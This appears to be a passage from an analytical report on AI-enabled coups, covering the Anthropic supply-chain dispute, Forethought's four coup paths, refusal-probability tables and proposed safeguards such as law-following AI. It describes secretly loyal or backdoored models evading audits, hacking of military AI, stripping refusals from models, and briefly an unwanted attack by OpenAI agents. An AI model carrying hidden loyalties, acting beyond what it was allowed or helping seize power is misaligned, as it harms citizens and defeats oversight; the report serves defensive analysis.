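The court papers for the Washington case collected in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, filed on 22 April, and one supporting the government, filed the next day. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, which shows that concern extended well beyond one political camp. However, organisations choose whether to file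 a brief, so the count does not measure public opinion.

Voters had to wait eight months after the designation to respond in the congressional elections on 3 November. The designation was still in force afterwards, and on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks".

Anthropic had support from investors and customers that did not depend on voters. The company had warned the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It still sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. A supplier that earned most of its income from the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

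### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

A contract term restrains officials who intend to keep their word. It also gives a worried official something to cite when a superior asks for a prohibited use. But Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude, so it could not have discovered a violation by itself. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders could do so even if its maker never learned of them.

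A refusal also has less effect when other companies can supply the technology. Forethought's paper recommends having several independent suppliers as a safeguard against coups, but this makes it easier for a government to replace any company that refuses. If four companies can do the work, three refusals achieve little if the fourth accepts. Companies could agree on common limits, although an agreement among competitors not to sell might raise questions under competition law. A law that limited the government itself would avoid this problem.

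The sanctions have made it riskier for other companies to refuse the department's demands. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic said the September ruling exposed American companies to punishment for such refusals (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly says the government may now be able to use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A supplier that expects this may accept terms it dislikes, and the public would then see no dispute.

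### If the disagreement had stayed secret

The press, courts and trade associations could respond because Anthropic objected and was free to say so. Its reputation for AI safety gave it a commercial reason to refuse openly. Trump and Hegseth also announced the sanctions publicly, on social media. A company that accepted the department's terms would have had no sanctions to challenge in court, and one working on a classified programme might have been unable to explain its objection publicly.

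An earlier surveillance programme shows how long such an arrangement can last. From 2006 a secret US court ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency records of millions of Americans' calls, showing who had called whom and for how long. The public had no proof of this until June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. That August a judge of the secret court wrote that no company receiving such an order had ever challenged it.

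Citizens could not easily challenge secret surveillance either. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about a different programme, which collected foreigners' communications, because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who had sued could not show that the government was intercepting their own communications. The checks worked much better after Snowden's disclosures. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection of call records, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The call-records programme had operated under the secret court's orders for seven years before the public had proof of it, and stopping it took two more years.

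## What changes when AI replaces the people who could refuse

Anthropic could refuse the Department of Defense because it had something the department wanted. Soldiers, clerks, engineers and bookkeepers have had similar power over anyone trying to seize a state, because he needed their work. Large undertakings still need many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI did this work, a usurper would have to win over far fewer people. The scenarios in this section assume AI that can do it, and some also assume robots that can replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

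### Taking an army without its soldiers

In Forethought's report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The simplest exploits a flawed command structure and requires no secrecy. A government buys autonomous weapons trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. The head of state gives an illegal order, and the weapons carry it out. In 2025, military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Designers could create the danger by removing those operators and leaving the AI to follow instructions as before.

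US law might allow an army of robots loyal to the president. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that such an army would violate the purpose of the constitution, but he was not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid it, because the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and was written without robots in mind.

A secret loyalty could give someone outside the chain of command control of weapons if a company's disloyal models helped design them. Davidson sees large technical obstacles to this. An army would use hundreds of AI systems in different equipment, and the plotter would need a hidden way to control enough of them while contractors and security staff checked the designs. The plotter also could not predict what tests people would invent. If a copy of the model survived, an auditor might discover the loyalty five years later.

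A hacker would not have to plant anything in advance, but he would have to break into many systems at once. That would be easier if one AI had designed most of them and reused the same software, because they would share weaknesses. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools attacks his own army's AI when the legislature opposes him. He disables some machines and uses the rest to impose martial law.

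Secret arms production is the only one of the four that could work against an army with no AI weapons. Building a private army today takes so many workers and so much time that someone would notice. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces its staff with AI and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small armed drones.

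None of these plans requires control of the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of the army's AI systems might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing helps whoever moves first, even though it sounds like a safe default for a machine. In 1920 Germany's generals declined to fight other German soldiers, so Ehrhardt's brigade took Berlin unopposed.

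### An elected leader with an AI workforce

AI could also help a sitting leader seize power without robot soldiers. In another scenario from Forethought, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help him win landslide elections, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

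Orbán and Chávez weakened democratic checks without AI. AI would let leaders like them make fuller use of the state's existing powers by doing work the state lacks the staff for. Suppose a tax authority has enough staff to examine one return in a hundred. With AI it could examine all of them, then prosecute only the government's critics, and each case might be legally sound. AI could also replace officials whose independence matters, such as those who run elections.

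A longer scenario from 80,000 Hours involves no violence. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges the country's AI projects under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a former rival control what the other council members learn, and could take over openly but don't need to. Nobody receives an obviously illegal order, so there is no clear moment to refuse.

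These paths weaken different parts of the defence:

| Path | Steps it removes or weakens | What opponents might still have |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Willingness and leverage, because no soldier has to agree | Detection, and time to object before the weapons enter service |
| Secret loyalty | Detection, and so recognition and common knowledge | Leverage and time, if an auditor finds it early |
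| Hacking | Detection and time, and commanders' leverage over their own forces | Human units and machines the hacker cannot reach |
| Secret arms production | Detection and time, and leverage if the new force is stronger than the army | Control of the chips, electricity and materials the factories need |
| AI-assisted executive coup | Recognition and common knowledge, and the willingness of officials | Courts and elections, often for years |

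### The five cases with AI in the ranks

AI would have made the most difference in South Korea in 2024 and Germany in 1920, where a power grab failed because people refused to cooperate. In Seoul, it could have replaced the troops who drove slowly and the soldiers who did not clear the chamber in time. Machines at the gates might also have kept out enough legislators to prevent the vote. But AI could not have voted in the legislators' place or replaced the judges on the Constitutional Court.

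Kapp's government collapsed because strikers shut down the economy and officials withheld money and official stamps. AI could do much of the work of a ministry or a central bank, and automated railways and power stations would have needed fewer of the workers who went on strike. But AI could not have mined the Ruhr's coal without capable robots. AI would have changed less in 1933, because Hitler already had the president's signature and the votes of other parties in parliament. The people who could have refused him were the Reichstag members whose votes he still needed for a lawful majority.

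Fujimori did not need AI to replace soldiers or voters in 1992, since the army obeyed him and most Peruvians approved. But if Montesinos had used an AI bookkeeper in 2000, it would not have leaked a videotape from his office. He would still have had to buy votes in Congress, and Channel N would still have been free to broadcast anything it received.

Hungarian voters removed Orbán, and AI could not have voted in their place. To close Tisza's 14.6-point lead, it would have had to persuade more than 7 per cent of all voters to switch from Tisza to Fidesz. Replacing the officials who counted the votes honestly might have been easier.

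Maduro's soldiers stayed loyal, so replacing them with AI would have added little to his power. Replacing people at the polling stations would have done more damage to the opposition's proof that it had won the election. That proof depended on 90,000 party representatives beside the voting machines and on people such as the election official who secretly gave an observer a tally sheet, and an automated polling station would have no such official. AI under Maduro's control would have helped him little against the US forces that seized him, unless it had given him far better weapons.

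### How much protection comes from the chance of refusal

A usurper is more likely to succeed if he needs fewer people's consent. Suppose his plan needs 20 army units, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal ruins the plan. If the units decide independently, the probability that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If he replaces 15 of them with AI that obeys every order, only five can refuse, and the probability that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

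AI that sometimes refuses would help less than its refusal rate suggests. Suppose the 15 AI units are copies of one model that refuses such an order 10 per cent of the time. Copies given the same order will tend to decide alike, so all 15 count as only one chance of refusal. That makes six independent chances in total, and the plan works with probability 0.9⁶, about 53 per cent. Real copies might differ a little, since each would see a different part of the situation.

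People do not decide independently either. Officers share training, commanders and news, and as in Seoul, each wants to know what the others will do. Davidson described on AXRP a tactic from Singh's work on coups that exploits this. The plotter gathers the senior commanders and announces that they have all agreed to the coup. When nobody objects, each concludes that the others support it.

The calculation can also account for a mood shared across the army. Suppose that half the time the army is so submissive that no human unit will refuse, and half the time each unit has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. Each unit's average chance of refusing is still 10 per cent, but the probability that all 20 human units comply is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 51 per cent. The table compares the results with and without a shared mood, assuming that each AI model's decision is independent of the army's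 mood.

| Who makes up the 20 units | All comply, if human units decide independently | All comply, if human units share a mood |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human units | 12% | 51% |
| 5 human units and 15 that always obey | 59% | 66% |
| 5 human units and 15 copies of a model that refuses 10% of the time | 53% | 60% |
| 5 human units and 5 copies each of three such models | 43% | 48% |
| 5 human units and 15 copies of a model that refuses 90% of the time | 6% | 7% |

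If human units tend to obey or refuse together, obedient AI raises the plotter's chance of success from 51 to 66 per cent, compared with 12 to 59 per cent if units decide independently. The rise is smaller because an army whose units act together is a weaker safeguard. However, in the half of cases where the mood is rebellious, four of the 20 units refuse on average, and a plotter who could manage without one unit may not manage without four. These figures assume that a single refusal stops the plot, which overstates the protection that refusal gives, since some past coups needed only a few battalions.

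The last row of the table is more encouraging. Fifteen independent units of human soldiers would all comply about 21 per cent of the time, so a single model replacing them would have to refuse at least 79 per cent of the time to be as good a safeguard. A model that refused 90 per cent of the time would be a better one. The danger therefore depends on how reliably the AI refuses as well as on how many people it replaces.

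### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

A usurper who controls the army still needs the country to function. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. The officers needed the rest of society to cooperate, and Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have let them replace that cooperation.

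Taxes give citizens another kind of leverage. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to work, and it loses that reason if AI companies provide almost all its revenue. Hadshar compares this with oil wealth in her interview for 80,000 Hours. She puts oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea.

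Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI wealth too. Or it may have stayed democratic because most of its revenue still comes from other sources, in which case a state that got almost all its revenue from AI would be in more danger. Three rough figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the wider research on oil and democracy is divided.

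AI revenue would probably shift leverage over the government as well as reduce it, because a government that depended on two or three AI companies for its income would have to keep their executives content. Chávez broke a strike at Venezuela's state oil company by dismissing 18,000 people, but a company run largely by AI would have few employees to strike against its owners or the government.

Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can still vote, so political rights do not depend only on economic usefulness. Hadshar agreed, and said she did not really expect the United States to take away the vote. She imagines elections continuing as contests over who offers the most generous state payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. The example of retired people is only partly reassuring, because they live in societies that need most other adults to work. It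 does not show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone.

### Obstacles a usurper would still face

Armies usually buy new technology slowly because, as Qureshi pointed out to 80,000 Hours, existing suppliers resist being replaced, procedures take years and officers distrust what they do not understand. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders believed they were racing the Nazis. She worries that armies will adopt AI slowly at first and then suddenly, before they have learned how to check it.

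Slow military procurement is a good argument against an early coup by robot soldiers. US defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, but a model that analyses intelligence is a long way from one that replaces an infantry battalion. The argument does not apply to secret arms production, which bypasses military procurement, or to a leader who uses AI mainly in civilian government.

Rival elites might resist. Hadshar thinks a usurper could buy them off, since AI could make anyone who owns shares or property extremely rich. But the elites would have good reason to distrust the offer. Montesinos had to keep paying his allies because he still needed them. According to Forethought, a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even his closest allies after a coup, so he could stop paying them. A minister who understood this would refuse the money, but it is unclear whether enough ministers would understand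 it in time.

A plotter might hesitate because he fears his own AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that an executive who could train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that it was also hiding something from him. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders. A model trained to pass the outsiders' tests might still fail the company's, which it had not been trained on.

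Filan answered that heads of AI companies already live comfortably, and that even a 5 per cent chance of handing power to the AI should deter them. Davidson partly agreed, because a plotter would probably have to put his systems into the army faster than he otherwise would, which would give one who took misalignment seriously a reason to stop. The Hugging Face attack gives executives some cause for concern, since OpenAI's agents carried it out and nobody at the company is known to have wanted it. But the people most likely to attempt a coup may also be the most willing to take such risks.

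If everyone had equally good AI, opponents could use it to expose a plot and plan their response. This would help with detection, recognition and common knowledge, but it would not give them control of the weapons. Davidson explained that a citizen's AI may give excellent advice about how to stop a president, but only the government can install software on its robots. Wide access to AI is therefore a better defence against secrecy and manipulation than against an army that already obeys one person. Access may also stay unequal, as Hadshar expects.

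Some human work may keep its value for a long time. Hadshar expects that manual workers could gain leverage at first, because office work may be easier to automate, and could use that leverage to demand better safeguards. Their advantage might be brief, however. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them, though robots would also have to become far more capable.

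Forecasts of full automation are too uncertain to show how long workers would have before AI could replace them. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. For the automation of all occupations, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date is very reliable.

Davidson takes the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States seriously but does not expect one to happen. He puts the chance at about 10 per cent, a number he calls "very made up". He reached it by supposing that two of the necessary steps were each about 40 per cent likely, which gives 16 per cent before accounting for other obstacles. He then wondered if the total should be higher, because either a company or a president might try.

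### AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders, including orders from whoever deployed it. Hadshar recommends that governments use it. It could have one advantage over a human official, because it would have a threshold of zero in the crowd model described for Seoul, meaning that its refusal would not depend on whether anyone else refused.

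Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest more specific rules in Forethought's report. An AI that does AI research should refuse to put secret loyalties into other models. Military AI should take major orders only from several officials together, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, they propose that autonomous weapons could be used against foreign invaders but should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Each weapon should also have an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

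Requiring AI to follow the law would have worked better in some of the historical cases than in others. A law-following system should have refused to help Yoon block the vote or to work for Kapp. But Papen had a presidential decree in July 1932, the Enabling Act passed with the required two-thirds majority, and Orbán made most of his changes through valid legislation. AI that followed the law might have helped carry out all three.

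The designers would also have to decide how AI should read an unclear law. It could follow what the law's drafters meant, but that would give great power to drafters with hidden intentions. It could predict how a court would rule, but then a corrupt court could take over the state. It could interpret the text for itself, but someone might find a loophole that nobody had considered. Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI should predict what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. Even then, people may disagree about what good faith requires.

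Too much obedience to the law could also be harmful. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. If California tried to leave the union illegally but with wide public support, an automated army would have to follow whatever response its designers had built in. At present nobody has to settle such questions in advance. Davidson agreed that some room for illegal change may be valuable.

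The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it not to help anyone gain extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's basic rules above instructions from businesses and users, so a customer cannot cancel them just by telling the model to ignore them. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. How much they would hinder a plotter depends on how often the models actually refuse, especially if he divided his plan into small requests that each looked like ordinary lobbying or computer security.

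AI companies can change the rules that make their models refuse requests, and a chief executive could order a version without them. Some company staff already use models with few restrictions for research. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could also try to train the refusals out of it. Forethought recommends that no executive be able to remove the rules alone, and that several people review how the most powerful models are used.

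A government could demand a more obedient model or buy from a company that offered one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that governments cannot change a supplier's terms by themselves. That is true of a signed contract, but the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic when the company refused new terms. The Washington court accepted that the way a supplier trained its model could be a risk to military operations, and a future government might use the same reasoning against a model trained to refuse illegal orders.

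Using AI from two companies would make refusals harder to remove. Davidson proposes that one company's AI could operate a military robot while another's could shut it down. A usurper would then have to corrupt both companies or persuade the army to abandon the arrangement, and more people would have a chance to notice the attempt. Constitutions divide power between institutions for the same reason.

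### How warnings could backfire

Raising public awareness would help with some of the six steps. Voters who understand flawed command structures are more likely to recognise one in a defence contract. Officials who have already discussed illegal orders know more about what their colleagues would do. But awareness cannot restore leverage that people have already lost, so it is most useful before governments widely deploy AI in place of people who could refuse.

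80,000 Hours says that work on the problem could make it worse. It could give ambitious people ideas or provoke opposition from those who expect to gain from concentrated power. And if everyone believes that rivals are planning to take control, some may try to do so first. Braley, Lenz and colleagues found a similar pattern among American partisans, who were more willing to break democratic norms when they thought the other side would. A campaign that exaggerated how many executives or politicians want absolute power might therefore encourage the behaviour it warned against.

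Safeguards against one potential usurper may also strengthen another. More government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but gives officials more control over the technology. Hadshar points out in her interview for 80,000 Hours that a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and that an audit for secret loyalties would remove this protection. Few people would want to rely on a company's good intentions, but even audits affect the balance of power between companies and the state.

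Hadshar tries to reduce these risks in her own writing. She first planned an article about AI-enabled coups but changed the subject to extreme power concentration, partly because the new title was less likely to start a political fight. She advises against publishing detailed plans, and 80,000 Hours recommends work that would be hard for a plotter to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules.

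The fear that public discussion could help someone seize power is strongest for technical methods that few people know. It is a poor reason to keep quiet about the general danger, since heads of state already understand that an obedient army is useful. Citizens can ask who commands a new weapons system, whether its AI will refuse an illegal order, and who can change whether it refuses. A plotter would learn very little from these questions.
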